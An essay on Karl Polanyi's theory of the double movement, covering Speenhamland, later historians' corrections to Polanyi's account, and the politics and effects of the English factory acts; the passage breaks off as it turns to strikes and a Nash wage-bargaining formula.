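# Polanyi's double movement: how societies have pushed back against markets, and whether they could do so after advanced AI

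## What Polanyi argued

Karl Polanyi (1886–1964), a Hungarian economic historian, set out the theory of the double movement in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that as markets spread over most of the world in the nineteenth century, people and governments put limits on them. These limits, which he called the countermovement, included factory laws, trade unions, tariffs, social insurance and central banks. Polanyi wrote the book during the Second World War to explain how a prosperous and mostly peaceful market civilisation had ended in depression, fascism and war. In his view, nobody can run a whole society by market prices for long, because the attempt does so much damage that people have to resist it, and their resistance keeps the market from working as its designers intended.

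### Economies inside and outside social rules

Trade is far older than the nineteenth century, but Polanyi argued that in earlier societies the economy was embedded, meaning that social and political rules governed it. A guild and its town decided how many apprentices a master could take and what he paid his journeymen. Land came with military duties, courts and political rank, so custom and law determined who could hold it and whether they could sell it. Even the mercantilist governments of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which promoted commerce as national policy, left these arrangements for labour and land mostly alone.

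Embedded economies could be harsh. England's Statute of Artificers (1563) compelled people to work, required seven years of apprenticeship and had public officials assess wages every year. The Act of Settlement (1662) tied labourers to their home parish, and a man who moved elsewhere risked expulsion even if he had a job there. These laws did not leave a labourer's pay or place in society to supply and demand. An economy is disembedded to the extent that it is free of such rules.

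The extreme case is the self-regulating market, an economy directed only by market prices. Polanyi argued that this would require everything used in production to have a market and a price, and all incomes to come from selling something. Governments could not fix or influence any price, supply or demand, and could adopt only policies that helped to make the market the sole organiser of economic life. He thought that no earlier society had tried this, and that nobody in England or France had even discussed a free labour market before the 1790s.

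Polanyi attributes the timing of this change to the cost of machinery. Under the older "putting-out" system, a merchant supplied cottagers with wool and collected the cloth. If trade stopped, the cottagers lost their living, but the merchant lost little because he had little money invested in equipment. Elaborate, specialised machines were a long-term investment that paid only if production kept going, so a mill owner needed to be sure of getting labour, land and money whenever he wanted them. In a commercial society that meant being able to buy them, so all three had to be for sale.

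### Labour, land and money

Polanyi defined a commodity as an object produced for sale. By that definition, labour, land and money are not commodities. Labour is human activity, which "goes with life itself"; land is nature; money is a token of purchasing power that banks and states create. He called them fictitious commodities because people trade them as if they had been made for the market. The fiction has real consequences, since wages, rents and interest rates rise and fall and businesses plan around them.

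The definition proves little on its own, since wild mushrooms aren't produced for sale either and the trade in them threatens no one. The argument depends mainly on a further point, that the fictitious commodities cannot be separated from the lives that depend on them. A merchant can leave an unsold coat in a warehouse, but a weaver who cannot sell his labour still has to eat. If he does sell it, whatever the buyer does with his labour also happens to him.

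If price alone governs labour, a fall in demand means hunger for some people and longer hours or lower pay for others. Polanyi thought the deeper injury was that settled country people lost their standing, craft, neighbourhood and self-respect as they became migrants. He was partly replying to historians who had shown that the average English worker was better off after the factories came. Polanyi accepted that incomes might have risen, but answered that a social calamity is a cultural event, which income figures do not measure. The reply has force, but it also makes his claim harder to test, because there are no statistics on cultural injury. Factory laws, social legislation and trade unions protected labour by deliberately making wages less flexible and workers less mobile.

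When market prices alone governed the use of land, people who lived off it had to compete with the cheapest producers anywhere. The most severe case came in the 1870s, when railways and steamships began to carry grain across the world at a fraction of the old cost. Polanyi estimated that this upset the lives of tens of millions of rural Europeans. He also warned that treating nature as merchandise could pollute rivers, spoil landscapes and leave a country unable to feed itself in wartime. Governments responded with land laws and tariffs on farm goods.

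Money differs from the other cases because here the victims were businesses. When a currency is tied to gold, prices in general can fall merely because gold is scarce, even if nothing has become cheaper to make. Suppose a mill sells its cloth for £100 and pays £95 in wages, rent and interest. If prices drop by a tenth, the cloth brings in £90, and unless those costs fall too, a sound firm makes a loss and may have to close. Central banks could soften such swings by managing the supply of money and credit. Polanyi found it paradoxical that capitalist production itself needed shelter from the self-regulating market. If factory owners also wanted protection, the countermovement cannot have been simply a revolt of the poor.

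### Speenhamland and the New Poor Law

Polanyi's main example of the creation of a labour market is England, and his account starts with an attempt to prevent one. On 6 May 1795, at a time of great distress, the magistrates of Berkshire met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury, and agreed to top up low wages to a minimum that depended on the price of bread. The money came from the poor rates, the local tax that paid for poor relief. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling (1s, or twelve pence), a labourer was to have 3s a week for himself and one shilling and sixpence (1s 6d) for his wife and for each other member of the family. When the loaf cost 1s 6d, these amounts rose to 4s and 1s 10d. A couple with two children was thus to have 7s 6d a week at the lower bread price and 9s 6d at the higher. If the man earned 6s, the parish paid the remaining 1s 6d or 3s 6d.

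Parliament never enacted this scale, but according to Polanyi most of the English countryside adopted it, and it amounted to a "right to live". He thought it did terrible harm. If the farmer in the example cut the man's wage to four shillings, the parish would make up the difference, so the farmer had no reason to pay more and the labourer had no reason to please him. Wages and the quality of work fell, and labourers who had tried to stay independent found that they could get a job only by going on relief. The Anti-Combination Laws of the time forbade unions. Polanyi wrote that if labourers had been free to organise, the same allowances might have raised wages, since men who had relief to fall back on could more easily refuse a bad offer.

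The Reform Act of 1832 gave the middle classes control of the House of Commons. Two years later Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, usually called the New Poor Law, which ended wage supplements and put local relief under central supervision. Able-bodied people in need were supposed to get help only by entering a workhouse, which officials deliberately made unpleasant so that only the desperate would apply. In practice, some relief outside the workhouse continued. Polanyi dated England's competitive labour market, and with it industrial capitalism as a social system, from this Act. People without property now had to sell their labour at the going price or face the workhouse. He said the countermovement began almost at once, with factory laws, social legislation and a working-class movement, though he thought workers lacked sufficient protection until the law recognised trade unions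 in the 1870s.

Later research has contradicted much of this story. Block and Somers (2003), in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, reviewed about forty years of work on the old Poor Law and found that the bread scale was neither universal nor continuous. Even in Berkshire, one historian's sample of sixteen parishes included none that used the scale throughout the period to 1834. Parishes turned to it, or to cheap grain and other substitutes, in the famine years of 1795, 1802–03 and 1812. Across more than seven hundred parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat, whether or not a parish used a scale. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that allowances created a growing demand for allowances. When the scale came back after 1813, parishes used it mainly to set relief for farm workers who had no work in winter.

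English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men in farming across the country grew by only about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831. Some of the extra wheat came from newly ploughed land, and the labour figures are rough, but these numbers are very hard to reconcile with a general decline in effort. Farm wages rose and fell over the period rather than declining steadily. On the oldest index, they rose from 53 in 1790 to 105 in 1812, fell to 72 in 1824 with the slump after the Napoleonic Wars, and recovered to 79 by 1834, even as prices were falling. Block and Somers also doubt that farmers could have cut pay at will and relied on the parish to make up the difference, since a good worker could often walk to a better employer in the next parish.

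The poverty was real, and Block and Somers trace it to the loss of rural crafts, to enclosures that took away gardens and grazing, and to a long fall in prices that the government made worse by returning the pound to its pre-war value in gold. They think relief rose in response to these losses and partly cushioned them. Any estimate of how much distress the return to gold caused is more speculative, because it depends on how the rural economy would have fared under another policy. The records are also incomplete, and for most parishes historians know the total spent on relief but little about who got it or on what terms.

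Polanyi went wrong because nearly every history he could consult relied on the report of the Royal Commission that had recommended the New Poor Law. The commissioners had collected hundreds of stories from local officials, most of them clergymen, and almost never questioned anyone who received relief. Polanyi also wanted to rebut the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who were using Speenhamland as proof that all state help for the poor backfires. He admired the municipal socialism of Vienna and wanted to show that the English failure was peculiar to a time when workers could not organise. In 1943, when the book had already gone to the publisher, the labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half of the manuscript and warned him that he was treating Speenhamland as far more universal than it was.

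The correction weakens Polanyi's argument as well as his example. If farmers were competing for labourers before 1834, then a labour market of some kind already existed, and the Act changed its terms without creating it. That removes the starting point of his sequence, in which protection follows almost as soon as the market arrives. The sequence was already shaky, because his own list of protective measures dates the first English factory inspectors to 1833, a year before the market they were supposed to be a reaction to. Much of his argument still stands, since Parliament did set out in 1834 to make people more dependent on wages and used a good deal of state power to do so.

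### Planned markets and unplanned protection

That use of state power is the basis for Polanyi's best-known claim against economic liberals, that "laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." The liberals held that free markets grow naturally when governments stand aside, and that interference comes later, from people with a programme.

For the first half he pointed to the 1830s and 1840s. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, known as the New Poor Law, needed central authorities to supervise thousands of parishes. Enclosing common land took many complex laws. Followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted freer markets, built a permanent administration with inspectors and statistics to create and maintain them. Three measures formed the core of the programme: the New Poor Law; the Bank Act of 1844, which tied the currency to gold; and the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, the tariffs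 that had kept imported grain expensive. Polanyi thought that each depended on the others. A manufacturer exposed to falling prices under gold could survive only if wages could fall too, and wages could fall only if bread was cheap and labourers had nothing but wages to live on.

For the second half, Polanyi took evidence from his opponents. In 1884 the philosopher Herbert Spencer, a strict believer in laissez-faire, published an indignant list of recent British laws that restricted economic freedom. They provided for food analysts and gas inspectors, outlawed coal mines with a single shaft, extended compulsory vaccination and protected child chimney sweeps. Spencer took the list as proof that liberals were betraying their principles. Polanyi replied that no single doctrine could have produced such a mixed list, and that most of the politicians who passed these laws believed in free markets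 and were dealing with one practical danger at a time. The jurist A. V. Dicey, himself a liberal, had looked for a collectivist movement in public opinion before the laws of the 1870s and 1880s and found no evidence of one except the laws themselves.

Polanyi's other main evidence came from comparing countries. Germany passed a law compensating workers for injuries in 1879, England in 1880 and 1897, Austria in 1887 and France in 1899. The sponsors of such reforms had almost nothing in common. Catholics and Social Democrats both helped bring about factory legislation in Germany, while the Church and its allies did so in Austria and the Church's enemies did so in France. Polanyi reasoned that if such different people enacted nearly the same laws at a similar stage of industrial growth, the cause must lie in the conditions they all faced.

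This is good evidence against a conspiracy, but weaker evidence that protection comes of its own accord. The countries were not independent cases, since their legislators could read one another's statutes and their industries competed in the same markets, so part of the likeness may be imitation. A list of laws that passed also leaves out the dangers that no legislature dealt with. "Spontaneous" can mean only that nobody coordinated the whole, because individual measures had campaigners and opponents, sometimes for decades.

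### Harm and leverage

Polanyi often wrote that "society" protected itself, but he explained that the challenge is to society as a whole while the response comes through particular groups and classes. He also saw that most groups want protection, so wanting it explains very little about why some groups got it. He argued that a group succeeds when it serves interests wider than its own and so wins outside support. This argument still doesn't explain why anyone with the power to refuse should give way.

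His own book contains cases that make this a problem. In England, by his account, powerful protective reactions followed the new labour market almost instantly. But where colonial rulers forced market methods on peoples who could not refuse them, Polanyi found "unspeakable suffering" and no protection to match it. India was his main example. Villages had once stored grain against a bad harvest. Under British rule that grain went into a national market, and when a local crop failed, railways could bring food in but the villagers could not afford it at the going price. The authorities offered paid public works so that people could buy food, but millions still died in three or four great famines in the second half of the nineteenth century. European states put up tariffs for fear of what Polanyi called a lesser peril.

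If societies gained protection in proportion to the harm markets did them, India should have had more of it than England. The two differed in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that harm alone does not bring protection. Polanyi called the colonised "powerless", which hints that the harmed may also need leverage, meaning the ability to put pressure on those who decide by withholding something they need or by threatening them. Workers can withhold labour, taxpayers can withhold money, conscripts can refuse to serve, and crowds can threaten a granary or a government.

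The revised history of Speenhamland partly fits this idea. Block and Somers note that farmers had a strong reason to support idle labourers through the winter, because men who left for the towns would not be there at harvest. The magistrates of 1795 were facing food riots while France was in revolution. But fear of unrest could also hurt the labourers. During the Captain Swing riots of 1830, farm workers across southern England smashed threshing machines, and the disorder helped turn the propertied classes against the old Poor Law. Threats can lead to a concession, a crackdown or, as with poor relief in 1795 and 1834, a concession followed by a crackdown.

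Inferring that a group had leverage from the fact that it won something explains nothing, because the outcome alone then decides whether we say it had leverage. We should instead identify what the harmed could withhold or threaten before anyone conceded, and look for evidence that this influenced the people who gave way. We should also allow for protectors who were not themselves victims. Polanyi thought that English workers were "hardly a factor" in winning the early laws that protected them, which would mean either that harm was sometimes enough or that someone else supplied the leverage. Does harm by itself produce protection, or must the harmed, or somebody acting for them, be able to impose consequences for refusal?

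## Who acted for society: the English factory acts

Children were the first people Parliament protected from the factory, although they could not vote, join a union or frighten a government. Between 1802 and 1850, a series of laws known as the factory acts limited the hours that textile mills could work children and, later, women. These laws challenge the view that protection goes only to people with leverage. Polanyi explained such cases differently, using his account of class interest.

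### Interests wider than a class

Polanyi accepted that classes carry out most social change, but he argued that a class's interest explains only what it tries to get, not whether it succeeds. Farmers always want a high price for grain, for example, but that doesn't explain why the people who bought the grain so often helped them to get it. Polanyi was answering liberals and popular Marxists, who he thought both wrongly assumed that a policy exists because some class makes money from it. Liberals blamed protection on the selfishness of landlords, manufacturers and trade unionists, while popular Marxists blamed tariffs, monopolies and wars on landlords and capitalists in search of profit.

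Polanyi answered that the outsiders had something at stake too. A tariff that enriched a manufacturer might also keep a district in work, and save its people from moving to jobs at which they were less skilled and less respected. He thought that people usually care more about standing and security than about income, and he pointed to laws from which no class made much money. One required bakers to wash their bakehouses with hot water and soap at least every six months. Another required cables and anchors to be tested. Such matters affect people in their roles as neighbours, patients or mothers, so churches, townships, clubs, parties and governments can all take them up. On this account, the trading classes led the spread of the market, and the old landed class and the new working class resisted it, even though those two classes wanted very different societies.

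Dale (2013), in *Duplos movimentos e forças pendulares*, describes the common criticism that Polanyi slips into functionalism, which explains why an institution exists by showing how it meets a need of society. But a town can need a sewer for fifty years without anybody building one. Dale cites the sociologist Ronaldo Munck, who asked who would rise spontaneously against the market, and why. The sociologist Michael Burawoy complained that in Polanyi's story disorganised people become organised as if by a miracle. Movements need money, allies and traditions of acting together, and people whom a market has just uprooted may have none of these.

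The word "protection" adds to the confusion. Dale points out that Polanyi's main text presents the Speenhamland allowances as protecting labourers, while his notes give them a nearly opposite purpose, protecting rural employers against rising wages in the towns. Employers as a group also need workers who are alive, healthy and educated, so a law that appears to restrain the market may help maintain it. According to an article in E-International Relations, the protesters who tried to save Istanbul's Gezi Park from developers in 2013 fit the idea of a countermovement, but so does the governing party that sent its youth wing against them, since it presented itself as a defence of community and Islam against globalisation. If both sides of a fight count as society protecting itself, we can't use the concept to predict who will win.

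Halperin (2004) makes a more damaging objection in *War and Social Change in Modern Europe*. She argues that nineteenth-century protection went mainly to classes that already had power. Landed families dominated almost every British cabinet until 1905. By her account, landowners across Europe suffered no serious defeat over tariffs, labour law or taxation until after the Second World War. Workers faced police, troops and restrictive contracts, and she thinks Polanyi greatly exaggerated what they won. Rulers who did protect the poor may have had their own reasons. Halperin quotes the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, who wrote that Roman emperors seldom cared about the poor as such but sometimes protected them so that they could go on paying taxes or serving in the army.

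The best reply to these critics starts from Polanyi's own concession that we have explained how a change took place only when we can point to the groups that brought it about. In *Polanyi's Double Movement and the Reconstruction of Critical Theory*, Fred Block tries to supply what Polanyi's account leaves out. He admits that the people who most need protection have the fewest resources, but argues that they can still win when the ruling groups are divided, because reformers at the top can then use pressure from below and governments find it harder to rely on force alone. Following the political scientist Frances Fox Piven, he adds that even poor people can disrupt routines that others depend on, by striking, blocking a road or refusing to disperse. Such actions often follow years of quieter agitation, and they require people to take risks for one another.

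Block's version improves on Polanyi's because it can be checked against events. But he designed it for countries that are at least nominally democratic, and early nineteenth-century Britain hardly qualified. Mill children also could not have organised a disruption themselves. The factory acts are therefore a hard case for Block as well as for Polanyi.

### From apprentices to the ten-hour day

The six main acts differed a good deal in whom they covered and how officials were to enforce them. The hours below exclude meal breaks.

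| Act | Who was covered | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day; no night work | Unpaid visitors chosen by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | None under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates, acting on complaints |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most powered textile mills | None under 9, except in silk; 9 hours a day under 13; 12 hours from 13 to 17 | Four paid government inspectors |
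| 1844 | The same, with adult women added | Usually 6½ hours a day from 8 to 12; 12 hours for women and ages 13 to 17 | Inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and ages 13 to 17 | 11 hours a day, falling to 10 in May 1848 | Inspectors |
| 1850 | Women and ages 13 to 17 | 10½ hours a day, 60 a week, within fixed opening and closing times | Inspectors |

The 1802 Act covered children already in public care. Parishes sent pauper children, some from as far away as London, to northern mills as apprentices, where they lived in dormitories and worked through the day or night. In 1784 a fever at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, had alarmed local magistrates, and the physician Thomas Percival urged limits on the children's hours. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner who employed about a thousand apprentices himself, sponsored the bill, and it passed with little opposition. Polanyi's account fits this case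 well because people outside the mills had their own reasons to care. A fever could spread beyond the mill, and parishes were legally responsible for the children. But the visitors appointed to inspect the mills were unpaid local men, a magistrate and a clergyman for each area, and in most places the Act had little effect.

Mills were turning to "free" children, who lived at home and whose parents sent them to work. Regulating their hours meant interfering with the parents' choices as well as the owners'. In 1815 Robert Owen, who ran the large mills at New Lanark in Scotland, proposed to bar children under ten from all textile mills, limit anyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day and pay inspectors. Peel took up the proposal, and Manchester spinners petitioned in favour of regulation. Opponents spent four years disputing whether long hours hurt children. A Manchester physician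 giving evidence to a House of Lords committee in 1818 would not agree that standing for twenty-three hours a day must injure a child. The law that passed covered only cotton mills, allowed twelve hours a day and provided no inspectors, and only two prosecutions had succeeded by 1825.

The campaign of the 1830s was far larger. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent near Huddersfield, learned about conditions in the worsted mills from John Wood, a Bradford mill owner who disliked what competition obliged him to do. In October 1830 Oastler published a letter in the *Leeds Mercury* comparing the children in Yorkshire's mills with the slaves whose freedom local reformers were demanding. Working men had begun to form "short-time committees" to campaign for a shorter working day, and in 1831 a group from Huddersfield agreed to work with Oastler despite their opposing politics. Michael Sadler, a Tory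 MP, then introduced a bill to limit everybody under eighteen to ten hours' work a day. In 1832 he chaired a committee that heard workers describe beatings, deformities and fourteen-hour days. After he lost his next election, at Leeds, Lord Ashley, an evangelical Tory, took over the bill.

Manufacturers complained that Sadler's committee had heard only one side. In April 1833 the Commons voted by 74 to 73 to send a royal commission to the factory towns, where the short-time committees held demonstrations against it. Edwin Chadwick, a leading member of the commission, also helped to write the report behind the New Poor Law. The commissioners accepted that factory work was harming young children, who could not make free bargains for themselves. But they thought adults could, and saw that a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen would stop the machines and so limit men's hours too. They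 recommended a much shorter day for the youngest children, which would let owners use two sets of them in turn while adults kept working. The Whig government defeated Ashley's bill by 238 to 93 and passed its own bill along the lines the commission recommended.

The new inspectors made the 1833 Act different from its predecessors. The four inspectors had only a few assistants to help them cover more than three thousand mills, but they could enter a mill, question workers and bring prosecutions, and they reported regularly to the Home Secretary. Their work was difficult because England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to judge from a child's size and appearance whether the child was old enough to work. In 1836 the government tried to let twelve-year-olds work a twelve-hour day again, but it dropped the bill after winning the first important vote by only two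 votes.

By 1844 the inspectors were providing independent evidence for further regulation. Sir James Graham, Home Secretary in the Conservative government of Peel's son, introduced a bill that reduced children's hours, required fencing around dangerous machinery and for the first time protected adult women. It also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. In March the Commons surprised the government by backing Ashley's ten-hour amendment by nine votes, but four days later it rejected both ten hours and twelve. The prime minister made clear he would resign rather than accept ten hours. In May the amendment lost by 297 to 159, and the rest of the bill became law.

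Ashley gave up his seat early in 1846 because he had changed his mind about the Corn Laws. John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer who represented Oldham, took over the ten-hour bill and lost by ten votes that year. In 1847 the bill passed its final Commons vote by 151 to 88. By then Peel had lost office, his party had split over the Corn Laws, and several members of the new Whig government supported the bill. Trade was so bad that many mills were already running fewer than ten hours a day, which made the warning that a shorter day would ruin the industry much less persuasive.

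Owners soon got around the new limit by calling in women and young people at different times between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night, so that inspectors could not easily tell how long anyone had worked. In February 1850 a court ruled this relay system legal. Parliament responded with the 1850 Act, which required women and young people to work within the same twelve hours, normally six to six, with an hour and a half for meals and an early finish on Saturday. In exchange, owners could work them half an hour longer each weekday. Ashley, who was back in Parliament, accepted the bargain, and many in the short-time committees thought he had betrayed them.

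### Why Parliament gave way

Plenty of evidence supports the religious and humanitarian explanation. Ashley spent much of his life on causes that brought him no money and cost him friends in his party. Oastler lost his post in 1838 after a quarrel with his employer, and later spent more than three years in prison for debt. Both men believed that people of rank owed protection to the poor, which fits Polanyi's picture of a landed class resisting the market. Polanyi credited the Ten Hours Act to "enlightened reactionaries". But compassion does not explain the timing, since the case for a ten-hour day was much the same in 1833, when the proposal lost by 145 votes, as in 1847, when it passed by 63. Compassion was also weaker where reform would have affected landowners. Farm children worked long hours outdoors, but Parliament passed no law about them until it restricted the use of travelling gangs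 in 1867. In 1844 John Bright, an MP from a Rochdale mill-owning family, told Ashley to look at the labourers of Dorset, the county Ashley represented.

Bright was suggesting that landowners were happy to regulate other people's businesses. Many contemporaries went further and saw the Act of 1847 as the landlords' revenge on the manufacturers, who had led the campaign against the Corn Laws. Revenge probably did motivate some protectionist squires, but it cannot explain the whole majority, which also included Whigs and radicals who favoured free trade. It also cannot explain why ministers from the landed class used all their authority to stop the ten-hour clause in 1844. Halperin's evidence that landowners controlled the state helps explain the factory acts in a more limited way, since most of the people who had to approve them did not own mills and could vote to protect children without losing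 money.

In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel proposed that some manufacturers gained from the 1833 Act. Water-powered mills had to stop when the river was too low or too high, and made up the time by running long hours when the flow was good, while steam mills could keep regular hours. Rural water mills also tended to rely more on young children. Limits on hours therefore raised costs for water mills more than for their steam-powered rivals in the towns. If the water mills produced less, the price of yarn would rise and the large steam mills would profit. This would explain why some big owners were willing to accept limited regulation while opposing a ten-hour day.

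Marvel identifies who might have benefited from the law but doesn't prove that they got it passed. Parliament let water mills make up some of the time they lost, which is odd if the law was meant to harm them. Steam already supplied most of the power in cotton mills, so the large owners were winning without the law's help. Many steam mill owners fought the 1833 Act and tried to loosen it in 1836, and most of the industry opposed the ten-hour bill. At most, the rivalry between steam and water may have weakened owners' resistance to the 1833 Act, which was less demanding than the ten-hour bill, and influenced its details.

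Workers played a larger part than Polanyi allowed when he called them hardly a factor. Burawoy (2013), in *Marxism after Polanyi*, treats the factory movement as a struggle that began in workplaces and built up from local to national organisation. The record of the short-time committees supports him. They sustained the movement that Ashley and Fielden spoke for, finding witnesses for Sadler, collecting signatures and holding meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire. They kept up the demand for more than fifteen years, often while the parliamentary leaders were discouraged.

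The men in these committees also stood to benefit themselves. In cotton spinning, a man operated a large machine called a mule while young assistants, known as piecers, joined the threads that broke. If the piecers had to stop after ten hours, the spinner could stop too. In 1984, the economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison argued that skilled men wanted the acts to reduce competition from cheaper women and children. That motive is plausible where women could do the men's jobs, but it is a poor explanation for restricting the work of piecers, who helped the spinner earn his wage and were often his own children or relatives. Without child workers, a spinner would have lost his assistants and often part of his family's income.

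No single group could have got all six acts passed. Peel and a worried public were enough in 1802, when the measure was weak and the children were already wards of the parish. The ten-hour day needed an organised movement in the mill towns, sympathetic men in Parliament and a split among those who governed. Block's account of divided elites fits 1847 closely. It also fits 1844, because the ten-hour majority vanished once the prime minister forced his party to choose between the clause and the government. Polanyi was right that the campaign had to draw support from outside the working class, but the votes changed with the politics even though the children's need stayed roughly constant.

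### What changed inside the mills

Laws alone had failed to protect children in 1802 and 1819, so the effect of the inspectors needs separate proof. The factory returns seem to provide it. Children under thirteen made up about 13 percent of cotton-mill workers in 1835 and about 5 percent in 1838, after the nine-hour limit had taken full effect. Such a large fall in three years suggests that many owners decided that employing two sets of closely regulated children was more trouble than it was worth.

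In 1980 the economist Clark Nardinelli challenged the usual conclusion from these figures. He compared the 1833 Act to a tax on child labour. By making young children more expensive to employ, it reduced their numbers for a time, but he argued that their share of factory work was falling anyway as machinery changed and families earned enough to keep them at home. On this view the law sped up a decline that was already under way. The later figures give him some support but also complicate his account. After 1844 an owner could employ eight-year-olds for half the day while they spent part of the rest at school. The share of under-thirteens in cotton then climbed to about 14 percent in 1874, as high as before, even though the inspectors were still there and wages had risen. Parliament had made it easier to employ young children part-time, and owners and parents responded.

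Even the fall between 1835 and 1838 may not be entirely real, because parents had good reason to say that a twelve-year-old was thirteen and surgeons could not always tell. Historians also disagree about how well the law worked in court. A. E. Peacock found in 1984 that magistrates, whom reformers often accused of protecting mill owners, convicted in most of the cases that inspectors brought. Nardinelli replied that the inspectors may have brought only cases they expected to win. Peter Bartrip argued that prosecutions were too few and fines too low to deter a prosperous firm. A high conviction rate is consistent with both objections and does not measure how many offences went unpunished.

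Later work on childhood has made it harder to treat the early decline in child labour as automatic. Carolyn Tuttle argued in 1999 that the new textile machines at first created jobs for which owners specifically wanted children. Jane Humphries (2010) read more than six hundred autobiographies by working-class men and found that boys were starting work younger during the industrial revolution, at about ten on average. If growth alone was going to end child labour, it took several decades to start doing so. Together these findings make it likely that the Act gave children in the 1830s years of shorter hours that they would not have had under the market alone, though neither finding proves that the Act was decisive in the long run.

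The feared economic damage did not occur. The economist Nassau Senior had warned that a ten-hour day would destroy the profits of British industry. Dale, in *Karl Polanyi’s The Great Transformation*, quotes Marx's reply that after the Act factory wages rose, mills hired many more people, and their products became cheaper and sold in new markets. These results are good evidence against Senior's prediction, but they don't show that shorter hours caused the boom, since Britain was also recovering from a slump, improving its machines and exporting to a growing world market.

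The textile industry adapted to the most famous of the factory laws within a few years and continued to grow, which is awkward for Polanyi as well. Dale shows that Polanyi, in his lectures, classed factory laws with minimum wages and trade union laws as basically incompatible with liberal capitalism, because they stabilised the price of labour and so impaired the labour market. Polanyi welcomed these laws, but he shared the liberals' belief that they made the system work less well. Protection can evidently restrain a market without starting to break it, at least when the cost is moderate and competitors at home face the same rule.

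### Protectors and their leverage

Mill children show that people can be protected without having leverage of their own. A child of nine had no vote, savings or union. Her labour was valuable to the mill, but she could not realistically leave or withhold it, since her parents usually needed her wage and another child could take her place. A theory that people are protected only if they can threaten the interests of their rulers is therefore wrong, unless it also counts the power of others who act for them.

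Those people had several kinds of power. Peel had a seat in Parliament and a mill owner's authority on the subject. Ashley had rank, a public platform and a vote in the Commons, where divisions were sometimes close. The short-time committees could gather large crowds at a time when ministers feared disorder. The effect of that fear on the factory acts is hard to isolate because of the larger conflict over the franchise and Chartism, the mass movement for the vote. In Oldham, according to the historian John Foster, working people who had no votes threatened to stop buying from shopkeepers who voted against their candidates. The town elected Fielden in 1832 and kept him as its MP until after the Ten Hours Act had passed.

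Oastler went beyond lawful pressure. At Blackburn in 1836, angry that magistrates were not enforcing the 1833 Act, he said that if they continued to ignore it he would teach the children how to damage the spinning machines with their grandmothers' knitting needles. This briefly gave the children a possible source of leverage, because they worked close to expensive machines and could have badly damaged them. The threat lost Oastler respectable allies, and there is no good evidence that it improved enforcement, but it shows that one of the movement's leaders did not expect compassion to be enough.

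Master sweeps sent small boys up narrow chimney flues to loosen the soot, and the boys suffered burns, suffocation and cancer. They were as helpless as mill children and had eloquent advocates, including Ashley. Parliament set a minimum age of eight in 1788, tightened the law in 1834 and in 1840 forbade anyone under twenty-one to climb. Sweeps went on using boys, and householders, some of them magistrates, went on hiring the sweeps. Effective enforcement came only with a licensing law in 1875. Unlike the mill children, climbing boys worked in ones and twos in private houses, with no inspectorate and no large group of adult workmates who, like the spinners, stood to gain from their protection.

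The comparison is imperfect, because a few thousand mills are much easier to inspect than a nation's chimneys. Still, the two histories suggest that advocates with little leverage can get a law passed, particularly when legislators have little to lose by it, but that getting people to obey it takes more leverage. Adult mill workers could complain to an inspector and had a reason to do so, and they kept up the pressure each time owners found a gap in the law.

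Some owners also had a reason to want legal limits. A manufacturer who shortened the day on his own might lose business to a neighbour who did not, even if both disliked what the work was doing to the children. This is market compulsion, the pressure on a firm to do whatever competition rewards or go out of business. In 1863 twenty-six pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law on child labour, explaining that competition prevented them from limiting hours voluntarily. A legal limit lets an employer shorten hours without being driven out of business. It also protects the healthy workforce that, as Dale points out, owners need as a group, although that need was weak in the 1830s, when replacements were plentiful and a mill lost little by wearing out one child and hiring another.

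Adult men in textiles got their shorter day mostly through these rules for women and children. No factory act of the period limited men's hours, and most MPs thought men should bargain for themselves. The campaigners knew that men were only about a quarter of the workers in cotton mills and could seldom run the machines without the others. B. L. Hutchins and Amy Harrison remarked in their early history of the acts that the men had fought from behind the women's petticoats. When the inspector Leonard Horner questioned workers in Lancashire in 1848, about seven in ten preferred the ten-hour day, although many earned less under it.

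The strategy depended on describing women as unable, like children, to bargain for themselves, and it gave employers a reason to prefer men for jobs with long or irregular hours. It also worked only while mills could not run without the protected workers. Owners had used relays of children to keep the men at their machines after 1833, and they used relays of women and adolescents after 1848. The 1850 Act fixed the working day for women and adolescents but not for children under thirteen. Some owners therefore sent the women and adolescents home at six and kept the men working into the evening with children to assist them, until Parliament closed that gap in 1853.

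## Strikes and the growth of labour law

Adult workers had leverage that mill children lacked, because they could stop work together and leave the owner with idle machines. An employer whose workforce walks out still owes rent and interest, and may lose customers to rivals who can deliver. When miners or railway workers strike, other firms soon have to stop as well, and ministers face shortages, lost revenue and fighting on the picket lines. Employers and governments can try to break the strike, as they did for most of the nineteenth century, but police, troops and strikebreakers cost money, and the workers may walk out again a year later. Some employers and politicians therefore came to prefer a settled procedure, in which a union spoke for the workers and kept them at their jobs while it negotiated. To get this, they had to accept workers' legal right to organise and bargain.

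If labour law grew this way, workers should have gained most when their strikes were most costly. British and American history only partly fits that prediction.

### The wage bargain

Economists often describe a wage bargain with this formula:

w = b + β(y − b − f)

Here w is the wage and y is the value of what the worker produces. The worker's fallback income, b, is what he could live on without this job, perhaps from other work, savings or strike pay. The firm's fallback profit, f, is what it could still earn without him. Neither side will accept less than its fallback, so they bargain only over the surplus, y − b − f. The worker's share of that surplus is β. The formula follows from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem. In the general form of that solution, the two sides settle on the wage that maximises (w − b)^β × (y − w − f)^(1−β), the product of their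 gains weighted by their bargaining strength.

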